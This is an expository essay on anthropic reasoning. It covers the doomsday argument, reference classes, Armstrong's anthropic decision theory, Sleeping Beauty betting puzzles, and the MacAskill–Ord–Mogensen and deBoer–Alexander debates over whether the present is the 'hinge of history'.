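Lacki asks which part of the doomsday argument produces its conclusion, and begins with a parable. A teacher tells a student that 109 billion people have been born so far. If exactly as many were still to come, we would be living at the centre of history. Copernicus taught that we are not at the centre, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is either below about 98 billion or above about 120 billion, and could be zero or countless trillions.

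The teacher's interval is just as valid as Gott's. If our position in history is random, there is a 95% chance that it lies outside the middle 5%, and the same chance that it lies outside the first and last 2.5%. We could also exclude a narrow band around one third. So Gott's interval does not follow from the idea that we are not special, because the teacher's interval allows an endless future.

The Bayesian version does not have this problem, since it penalises large totals directly. *The Noonday Argument* shows that the penalty does not depend on being early. Suppose you learned from some quirk of physics how many places you were from the middle of history, but not how many people came before you. Your chance of having any particular place would still be 1/N, which shrinks as the total number of people, N, grows, so you would still shift towards smaller totals.

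Lacki argues that a theory with more possible outcomes deserves this penalty when only one of them can happen, but not when they all happen together. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 800 billion fish, and you wonder whether fish are conscious. If the reference class includes all conscious beings, the fact that you are human counts about 100 to 1 against fish being conscious. For an ordinary experiment to give that result, the theory that fish are conscious would have to imply that only about one human in a hundred is conscious. Finding yourself conscious and human would then be surprising. But all 8 billion humans are conscious whether or not fish are, just as the first 117 billion people exist whether or not trillions more follow.

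This is the clearest account of where the doomsday argument departs from ordinary sampling. It leaves unexplained how we can learn anything in a universe where every possible observation is made somewhere, the problem that led Bostrom to adopt SSA. Lacki answers this by separating theories about what the world contains from beliefs about where in it you are. Learning your location changes your beliefs about where you are, but it changes your confidence in the theories only if they differ over what physically happens there.

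### Alice in overlapping classes

Brewer and colleagues, who accept the doomsday shift, argued in October 2026 that the reference class problem is only apparent. In one of their examples Alice, still in her prison cell, knows that she was born in Wales. She has read about countries but never learned their populations. If she starts out treating every split of population between Wales and the United States as equally likely, her Welsh birth raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from one half to three quarters. Wales is in fact the smaller, but her conclusion is reasonable, and most people who reason this way will be right.

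Alice could also treat herself as a random draw from the United Kingdom and North America together. The formula looks different, but Brewer and colleagues show that the Welsh share of this larger class equals the UK's share of the class multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Alice's birth is evidence that each of these shares is large, and she can work with whichever one interests her.

They then give Alice a known birth rank and place her in two overlapping classes, *Homo sapiens*, with N_S members, and the genus *Homo*, with N_H. Her share of the genus is

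(N_S ÷ N_H) × (1 ÷ N_S) = 1 ÷ N_H.

Alice can run one doomsday argument for the species and another for the genus, and both count against large totals. They conclude that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the substance, provided the class is large enough for the question. If Alice narrowed the class to herself alone, she would no longer divide by N and would return to full non-indexical conditioning (FNC).

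The formula is correct, and the conclusion holds for the genus *Homo*, since adding 40 billion earlier members only moved Bostrom's example from 98.1% to 97.8%. But the conclusion fails when the class also contains a quadrillion others whose number does not depend on our future. As the human total rises from 200 billion to 200 trillion, the human share of that class rises from 0.02% to about 17%. Because Alice is human, this favours the larger total by a factor of more than 800, which nearly cancels the factor of 1,000 against it. Brewer and colleagues allow for such links between the unknown quantities, but this one removes almost the whole shift. Requiring the class to be large enough also sets no upper limit on its size, so with the same birth rank Alice can give the smaller total a probability of 98% if she leaves the fish out of the class, or 6% if she includes them.

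## Replacing probabilities with bets, 2011 onwards

If the probability of a short human history depends on whether we include fish in the reference class, that probability may not exist. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) therefore leaves open the probability that you live early in history and asks only how you should act.

Armstrong's test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. How confident of heads should she be when she wakes? "Halfers" say one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because over many repetitions of the experiment, a third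 of her awakenings would follow heads.

When applied to awakenings instead of people, SSA gives the halfer answer and SIA gives the thirder answer. A halfer who learns that it is Monday, the earlier day, raises the probability of heads from one half to two thirds. This is a small version of the doomsday shift, because being early counts as evidence that there are fewer awakenings. A thirder raises the probability from one third to one half.

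Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the days apart, so if she accepts a price x on Monday she will accept it on Tuesday too. If she wants as much money as possible in total, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

She should pay up to two thirds of a pound, which is what a thirder would expect the coupon to be worth. If she instead thinks of the two awakenings as two people and cares about their average gain, tails counts as a single gain of 1 − x. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay only up to 50p, like a halfer. Both calculations assume that the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails.

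The general rule is to choose as if you were deciding for everyone in your situation. You judge the results by your own values and use non-anthropic probabilities, which are those an outsider would give to each possible world without considering who you are in it. The rule can also cover people who are not exact copies of you if their decisions are linked to yours. Armstrong accepts a link only if it would hold when everyone involved believed in it. For example, identical people who believe they will all choose alike will do so, but a link that has them choosing differently fails because they would still choose alike even if they believed in it.

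### A ticket on the human future

In Bostrom's example above, the priors are 5% for a total of 200 billion people and 95% for 200 trillion. A machine offers person number 117 billion a ticket that pays $1 if the total is 200 billion and nothing if it is 200 trillion. Only one person has that birth rank in either history, so the machine sells at most one ticket.

For a buyer who values total welfare (a total utilitarian), the expected gain at price x is

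0.05 × (1 − x) − 0.95 × x = 0.05 − x

so the ticket is worth up to 5 cents. A buyer who values average welfare (an average utilitarian) divides each gain or loss by the number of people who ever live. If the smaller total is N, the larger is 1,000N, and the expected gain is

0.05 × (1 − x)/N − 0.95 × x/(1,000N) = (0.05 − 0.05095x)/N

which is positive for any price up to about 98 cents.

The lower price matches the probability of the smaller total without the doomsday shift, and the higher price matches the probability with it. Both buyers think the smaller total has a 5% chance, but the average utilitarian pays more because a dollar raises average welfare a thousand times as much in the smaller population.

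The match also holds for people who don't know their birth rank. Suppose the machine offers everyone in history a ticket before they learn their rank. They all make the same choice, so the machine sells a thousand times as many tickets in the larger population.

| | Highest price if nobody knows their rank | Highest price for person number 117 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarian | $0.00005 | $0.05 |
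| Average utilitarian | $0.05 | $0.98 |

The top row matches the probabilities that SIA gave the person with amnesia before and after learning their rank, and the bottom row matches those from SSA. But here the prices differ because the number of tickets sold differs, not because anyone changes their mind about the size of the population.

An average utilitarian also has to decide whose welfare to include in the average. Including a quadrillion fish lowers the price from 98 cents to 6 cents, just as adding them to the reference class lowered the probability. Armstrong points out this parallel between SSA and average utilitarianism. On this approach, the reference class does express an ethical judgement about who counts, which Neal had complained was the most it could express.

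Paying 98 cents looks like fear of extinction, so Armstrong compares two tickets with the same chance of paying out, one if humanity has a long history and the other if an unrelated event happens. With the numbers above, each has a 95% chance, but an average utilitarian values the second about 51 times as highly because it might pay out even if the population is small. Armstrong calls this preference a quirk of the person's values.

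The same person may not care much about preventing extinction. In a later post, *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong notes that average utilitarians want future generations only if they will raise the average. If future people would be exactly as happy as everyone before them, the 98-cent buyer has no reason to prevent extinction apart from the harm to its victims.

The post also considers whether to use a resource now or invest it for the next generation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another generation will follow, and that it would increase the number of people who have ever lived by 20%. A total utilitarian will invest if the resource would grow by more than 25%, but an average utilitarian only if it would grow by more than 50%. The average utilitarian seems more worried about the future, although neither has inferred anything from being early in history.

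### Whose winnings count

Armstrong's results suggest that the two sides of the doomsday dispute may differ in what they value, or in whose decisions they count as linked to their own. This explains the dispute only in part, because Leslie and Bostrom were arguing about what to believe, and you can accept their argument without caring about average welfare. Armstrong shows that someone could bet as they recommend without sharing their belief.

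The diagnosis works better for Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion philosophers making the same bet and the smaller one contains one. A total utilitarian should accept odds of a trillion to one on the larger universe, because if that universe is the real one, the bet wins a trillion times. A selfish philosopher counts only their own winnings and, by Armstrong's account, should bet at even odds.

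Most people who bet want the money for themselves, but selfishness is hard to define. Armstrong imagines that heads creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when heads creates Snow White, so she will pay up to two thirds of a pound for the coupon on tails. If she identifies with whichever woman heads creates, she will pay up to half a pound.

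The ticket raises the same difficulty. A selfish buyer could identify with whoever has birth rank 117 billion in either history, and pay 5 cents. Or the buyer could imagine being certain to exist in both histories, with an equal chance of being anyone. Having this rank is then a thousand times as likely in the short history, so the buyer would pay 98 cents. To choose, the buyer has to decide whether they were bound to exist, a point on which Olum and Leslie disagreed. In the discussion under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong concedes that selfish values are "more tricky".

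Leslie defended the emerald bet by counting how many people would win. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Adlam replies that a person placing a bet normally wants to win it and doesn't care how many strangers win.

In one of Adlam's examples, scientists make five copies of you, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year. Each copy then wakes and must bet on its own number before it can notice its size. The copies should bet on 1 if you care about them all equally, because two of them will win, but on 10 if you care about them in proportion to their mass. Adlam concludes that the probabilities in such bets only express how much you care about each person, and that it isn't irrational to care about some people more than others.

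Adlam's argument is a good reply to Leslie's count of winners, but it is weaker against the doomsday argument because it concerns identical people who all exist in the same world. The probability that 200 billion humans will ever live is a probability about whole worlds, and Adlam allows that there may be a right way to assign those.

### Bets that lose either way

Other philosophers have used bets to work out what Beauty should believe. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails, and each time she wakes she bets $10 on heads, all at even odds. A tiny bonus makes each bet attractive. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

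A halfer can avoid the sure loss by remembering that she will bet twice after tails. Together, the waking bets then win $10 on heads or lose $20 on tails, so she refuses them. But Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that a thirder who reasons this way can lose too. She bets $15 on heads on Sunday, and each time she wakes she takes a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Since she gives tails a probability of two thirds and counts on winning $10 if it comes up, the waking bets look just worth taking. She also loses $5 whichever way the coin lands.

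| | Considers only what her present choice causes (causal decision theory) | Also counts the matching choice on the other day (evidential decision theory) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfer | Loses | Safe from these bets |
| Thirder | Safe from these bets | Loses |

A Dutch book therefore tests a belief and a decision theory together. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, tries to settle the matter in halfers' favour by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem, since on Monday Beauty has not yet made her Tuesday choice. But the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, so a causal theorist has good reason to treat the two choices separately.

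Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, reaches the opposite verdict by treating each bet as a fraction of Beauty's wealth. Beauty follows the Kelly criterion, betting so that her wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds she should stake a third of her wealth on tails whenever she wakes. She gets this answer whether she plans on Sunday, giving heads a probability of one half, or calculates on waking, giving it one third. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase growth is safe from Dutch books, whereas a halfer is not. However, this halfer judges each waking bet on its own. A halfer who allowed for betting twice after tails would be repeating the Sunday calculation, and would refuse the losing bets in Abramowitz's example.

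The doomsday argument is harder to justify with decision theory than either the halfer or the thirder position. According to *Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, SSA leads to the decisions you would have wanted to make in advance only if the reference class is limited to observers with exactly your evidence. The doomsday shift requires a class that includes people with other birth ranks, and the post says no standard decision theory justifies using such a class.

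A buyer who accepts the doomsday shift and wants to make money would pay 90 cents for the ticket. In 100 histories that matched the prior, 100 such buyers would pay $90 and collect $5. Counting people instead of histories gives the same result, because each history has one buyer. Leslie's best reply is that there is only one history, and the 5% prior measures our uncertainty about it. If all 100 existed, he could accept a price of 5 cents, as both sides do when the populations are all real.

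Beauty's two choices are identical, but most people's choices resemble each other only loosely. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a woman whose forgetful twin must make the same decision twice. They model the twin as consulting three simulated copies of the woman each time. The woman can't tell whether she is one of the six copies, so she gives herself a one-in-seven chance of being the original. With beliefs of this kind, causal decision theory can endorse the plan that was best in advance, as long as the other person's choice depends smoothly on yours. If the dependence has sudden jumps, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about who you are will lead the theory to endorse that plan.

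Armstrong's rule therefore depends on a disputed view of linked decisions, which a strict causal theorist will reject. It also leaves open how people with different interests should divide what they gain by cooperating. Neither problem affects the price of the ticket for person number 117 billion, because that person is the only buyer.

Since the bets are inconclusive, the argument about Beauty continues on other grounds. Elga pointed out that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, after her first awakening. If she knows it is Monday, she should then give heads a probability of one half, which implies one third before she knows the day. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends this reasoning. Zhang objects that knowing the coin is still to be tossed is extra information. If the toss was on Sunday, Zhang puts heads at two thirds on Monday. But the time of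 the toss doesn't seem like it should matter so much, since Beauty's Monday is the same either way.

### Whether beliefs can be left out

In the discussion under his post, Armstrong considers someone who may have an exact copy elsewhere in the universe, a brain that formed by chance. He says that you would be both the person and the copy, and he asks anyone who wants a probability, "what do you need to know this for?"

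DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) objects to fitting beliefs to decisions in this way. If the right probability depends on your decision theory and how altruistic you are, a change in your ethics should change your view of what the world is like. DiGiovanni calls this "bizarrely ad hoc", and adds that even someone who only ever made one decision would have reasons to believe some things and not others.

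One reader answered with a comparison to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before the blue or after it, but if you follow both recipes you will add it twice. Likewise, you can allow for Beauty's extra awakening in the probability of tails or in the amount at stake, but not in both. This explains why the thirder in the table loses. It doesn't settle whether the probability should include the extra awakening when no money is at stake and we want to know how long humanity will last.

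Armstrong's theory answers that question because it starts from the ordinary probabilities. In the ticket example, the chance of a short history is 5% before anyone considers their values. Another reader complained that this outside view is an awkward way of "sneaking in" probabilities. Armstrong correctly replied that SSA and SIA need the same starting point, but Armstrong's rule does not change the 5% and gives someone who already accepts the doomsday shift no reason to abandon it.

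In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, Armstrong treats SIA and SSA as correct answers to different questions. Suppose history runs many times and is short in 5% of runs. Of all the people with birth rank 117 billion, 5% live in short histories. Now suppose a time traveller picks one person at random from each complete history. Of the people picked who have that rank, 98% live in short histories. Armstrong argues that your birth rank gives you extra reason to worry about the future only if a time traveller tells you that you were picked this way.

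## Whether our own time can be unusually important, 2019 onwards

A person picked at random from all of history would almost certainly not come from its most important century. Carter, Leslie and Gott used our supposedly random place in history to forecast how long humanity will last. Since 2019, philosophers have also used it to argue that the present is not exceptional.

The philosopher Derek Parfit was one of those people. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and later called our time "the hinge of history". The astronomer Carl Sagan similarly thought that we live in a "time of perils", when we can already destroy ourselves but are not yet wise enough, or spread over enough planets, to be safe. Others expect a technology that will let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this technology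 will be artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human intelligence.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, questioned whether our time is unusually important in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. At 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they should probably wait unless the present offers much better opportunities. MacAskill therefore calls a time influential if spending a given amount directly at that time can be expected to do a lot of good. This depends on what people can know at the time, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it was not influential in this sense.

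### A tiny prior and the evidence against it

MacAskill first supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. That alone gives an expected future of a million centuries, so the prior that ours is the most influential century is about 1 in 1,000,000. Later centuries have less of the future left to influence, but even if we consider only the first tenth of the million centuries, the prior is 1 in 100,000.

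Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, of about 10,000. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case that we live at the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about future technology. MacAskill doubts that these arguments are stronger evidence than one good trial, let alone 3,000 times as strong.

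MacAskill also considers how often people would have wrongly thought they lived at the hinge. If they would have made this mistake in only one of the past hundred centuries, the Bayes factor is at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. One in a hundred is a generous assumption, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. If they would have made the mistake in ten of those centuries, the maximum factor falls to 10.

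Improbable things happen all the time, of course. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe your eyes when you see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that we should react in the same way to an argument that puts us at the hinge of history, and suspect the argument. People easily overrate whatever is in front of them. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si was wrong about the 10,000 ages but not about the opportunity.)

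The later paper asks whether we are among the million most influential people ever, given that an astronomical number of people will live. Under SSA, your prior for being among the m most influential of n people is m/n.

| People still to come | Prior for being in the top million | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | About 10 million |
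| A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | About 10¹⁷ |

The smaller prior roughly equals the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. SIA makes no difference here, because the calculation takes the total population as given.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis is no longer Parfit's claim. Parfit thought our time was critical because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity survives. Anyone who knew that version to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction.

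If we say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, the prior is much larger. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. Under SSA, the prior for being in the top million is

the sum of (1/n) × P(N = n) over all n,

which is the average of 1/N. It is easy to confuse this with 1 divided by the average of N. If N is equally likely to be 1 or 999, the average of N is 500, but the average of 1/N is about one half. Mogensen supposes that there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times the smaller prior in the table.

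The correction is right, but it helps Parfit less than it seems to. Someone who starts at 1 in 77,000 still needs a Bayes factor of over 8,000 to reach 1 in 10. The increase also comes entirely from futures in which almost nobody follows us, so it doesn't raise the probability that we are both highly influential and have a vast future ahead.

### Ord's case for an early turning point

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risk, argued in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post that a uniform prior over all future centuries is wrong. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones. If the chance per century is constant, the first occurrence is more likely in an earlier century than in a later one.

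We don't know that chance. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and n periods have passed without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives

P(event in the next period) = 1/(n + 2).

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and changes the answer to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, but Ord thinks we should count lives rather than centuries, since more can happen in a crowded century. He counts the next century as about a twentieth of human history on this measure. The last row of the table applies his method to births, with 117 billion so far and 130 million a year to come.

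| What we count | Laplace's prior | Jeffreys's prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4,002 |
| Lives, by Ord's estimate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Births, by PRB's estimate | 10% | 5% |

Ord notes that this kind of prior also leads to Gott's rule, but he doesn't claim that it is the only reasonable one. He mainly argues that MacAskill's conclusion depends on the prior, and that even someone unsure which prior to use should give a substantial probability to our time being the hinge of history.

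MacAskill answered that Ord had calculated the probability of a different claim, because a lock-in this century would not make us the most influential people if we could do nothing about it. He also thought the rule went wrong for other superlatives. The first person ever would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the strongest. These add up to only 3/4, even though one of the three must be the strongest.

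Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit strength, because a strong person today doesn't prevent a stronger one tomorrow. He would use it only if the total population was radically uncertain or if an early event would rule out later ones. He also argued that MacAskill's prior proves too much, because it seems to imply, before anyone has looked at the dangers, that extinction or lock-in next century is almost impossible. This reminded him of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher.

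In the later paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He objects that it depends heavily on the choice of reference class, as Gott's forecasts do, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people probably lived in the past. The second objection is a good one against applying the rule to influence in general, but it has less force when the rule is applied to extinction, which we know hasn't happened yet.

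MacAskill accepts that early people may well have more influence, but wants to count this as evidence rather than as part of the prior. By Bayes' theorem, either gives the same result as long as we count it only once. But if it is evidence, it is far stronger than the evidence from a clinical trial. MacAskill points out that economic growth can't continue at anything like its present rate for long. After 10,000 years of growth at only 2% a year, there would be 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the Galaxy. So if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth, there is about a 10% chance that it falls within a 10,000-year period that includes our own time. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives our century a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million prior in the 2019 post.

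MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, though probably not now. He expects them later because influence grows with knowledge. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future directly, and our successors will know more than we do. Mogensen replies that this argument implies that we are more influential than everyone before us. If 100 billion people have lived so far, then under SSA our chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Someone who relies on MacAskill's first argument should therefore be suspicious of this one.

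### Importance as evidence of an early end

MacAskill doubts our importance because the future may be vast. Andreas Mogensen's earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), takes our importance as given and concludes that the future is probably short.

The paper measures your importance by the largest expected difference any action open to you could make to the total value of human history. It assumes that 10 billion people will live during the time of perils, that all of them are at least as important as we are, and that nobody else is as important. One person in ten is then this important if humanity dies out after 100 billion people, and one in 10,000 if 100 trillion people live. Under SSA, being this important is a thousand times as likely in the short history, so learning that you are this important raises the probability of early extinction from a prior of 5% to 98%.

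The arithmetic is the same as for the doomsday shift, with importance in place of birth rank. Mogensen accepts SIA and agrees that it defeats the original doomsday argument, but holds that it can't defeat the argument from importance. SIA multiplies the odds of the larger population by a thousand. You then notice that you are "here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies in either history, and under SSA this divides the odds by a thousand. Learning your birth rank doesn't change the odds again, because being here now already implies that you are among the first 100 billion people. But it doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen thinks you should divide the odds by a thousand again when you learn that you are.

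The second division is the argument's weakest step, because it counts the same evidence twice. All the important people are among the first 100 billion, who exist in both histories. Once you know you are one of those 100 billion, your chance of being important is 10% whether or not trillions more people follow. Discovering that you are important is then no evidence about how many will follow, so the probability of early extinction stays at 5%.

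Mogensen allows that the order in which you learn these facts matters. If you learned of your importance first, that would cancel the effect of SIA, and learning your location would then produce the doomsday shift. But the order should not change the conclusion, because you divide by a thousand only once when you calculate the probability of being both early and important, whichever fact you learned first.

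The argument works for someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA, but it gives them the 98% they already had from their birth rank.

Mogensen leans towards resolving the problem by denying that we are important. If nothing that you or I do can change the risk of extinction, we are no more important than people in safer times, even if we live at a critical moment. But it would be strange to learn this way that campaigns against nuclear weapons are useless, and the answer doesn't help anyone who rejects SIA, because they still have to account for their birth rank. Supposing instead that the danger will never pass wouldn't help much, because at a 15% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000.

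### DeBoer and Alexander on a single lifetime

In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, made a similar case against people who expect AI to transform the world soon. He assumed that our species will last 300,000 years in total and that a long life lasts 100 years. Such a life covers 0.03% of human history (deBoer wrote 0.33% by mistake), so he argued that it would be odd if it included the most important part. He suggested that many who disagree need their own times to be important because they think they are important themselves. He allowed that we might live in a special time, but called this an "extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

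In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that the closest humanity has come to destroying itself was probably a Soviet false alarm in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime. On deBoer's reasoning, this would be an astonishing coincidence. Alexander thinks the mistake is to treat all events as evenly spread over calendar time. Asteroid strikes are, but great playwrights are more likely to appear when there are more people, and dangerous inventions are more likely when technology is advancing quickly.

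| What we assume the event is spread evenly over | Share that falls in deBoer's lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People | 7% |
| Growth in world output, in proportion to its size | 20% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | 66% |

The first row allows for a full century of life, and the second is the share of all humans who are alive now. The last two cover only deBoer's life so far. Alexander prefers proportional growth, because a new tractor that adds a hundred bushels to a harvest of 10,000 matters less than the invention of farming. After also looking at productivity, he guesses a 15% chance that the most important advance so far would fall in a given modern lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, so he puts the chance of another in our lifetime at about 30%.

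This estimate is rough because it infers a rate from only two events. If such revolutions come at random as technology advances, the usual 95% interval for the chance of another within one lifetime runs from about 4% to 66%. Even the bottom of that range is more than a hundred times deBoer's 0.03%, so Alexander is right that the idea isn't absurd.

DeBoer replies in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. This doesn't follow if extraordinary times have large populations. About 17% of all births have come since 1750, in little more than 0.1% of our species' history. DeBoer adds that by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s or 1910s had as much cause to feel special as we do. That is true, but people in both decades would have been right to feel special, because they lived through some of the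 greatest changes in history.

DeBoer's better point is that progress has slowed. An American taken from 1910 to 1960 would find plumbing, electricity and cars almost everywhere, whereas one taken from 1960 to 2010 would find mostly better versions of familiar things. This evidence about the pace of technological change would count against expecting a revolution soon even if we had never thought about our place in history.

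### Once you know the date

Alexander separates how surprised you should be to witness an event from how probable the event is. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of everyone who has ever lived would be there to see it, so being one of them would be no more surprising than being born in North America. But this doesn't mean the world has a 7% chance of ending in our lifetime, because the end might come millions of years from now, after trillions more people have lived. Alexander says he doesn't know how to calculate that probability.

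The two questions also have different answers for events we welcome. About 3% of the people born so far were alive when astronauts first walked on the Moon, so being one of them is mildly surprising. But in early 1969 the chance of a landing that year depended on the rockets, and lowering that estimate to 3% would have been foolish. One commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post pointed out that his kind of prior would have given far too little probability to humans reaching the Moon within their first million years. Another replied that Ord's prior would have given too little probability to humans taking that long.

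MacAskill's use of SSA runs into the same problem. Suppose that history lasts n centuries, all with equal populations. Someone who doesn't know the date has a 1/n chance of living in the most influential century. We do know the date, so we have to ask whether the twenty-first century is the most influential one. Every history of that length contains exactly one twenty-first century, so living in it is no evidence about which century matters most. To give the twenty-first century a 1/n probability of being the most influential, we would have to start by treating all centuries as equally likely, which is an assumption about history that SSA doesn't supply.

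Alexander similarly argues that clear evidence can outweigh a low prior. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should conclude that they were born there. Nobody has such clear evidence that we live at the hinge of history, so MacAskill's warnings about bias and past false alarms still apply. These warnings are based on how often people have misjudged their own times, which we can study without assuming that anyone was drawn at random.

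In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he now trusted detailed reasoning about how the world works more than the thought that we could have lived at any time. He had compared the two informally and found that detailed reasoning had led to better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He now thinks that the next five to ten years are special, partly because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He wished he had kept a more formal record, and said that forecasters with the best track records did not share many of his views. Successful predictions are a reason to take detailed reasoning about the coming decade seriously, but they don't show whether a century thousands of years from now will matter more.
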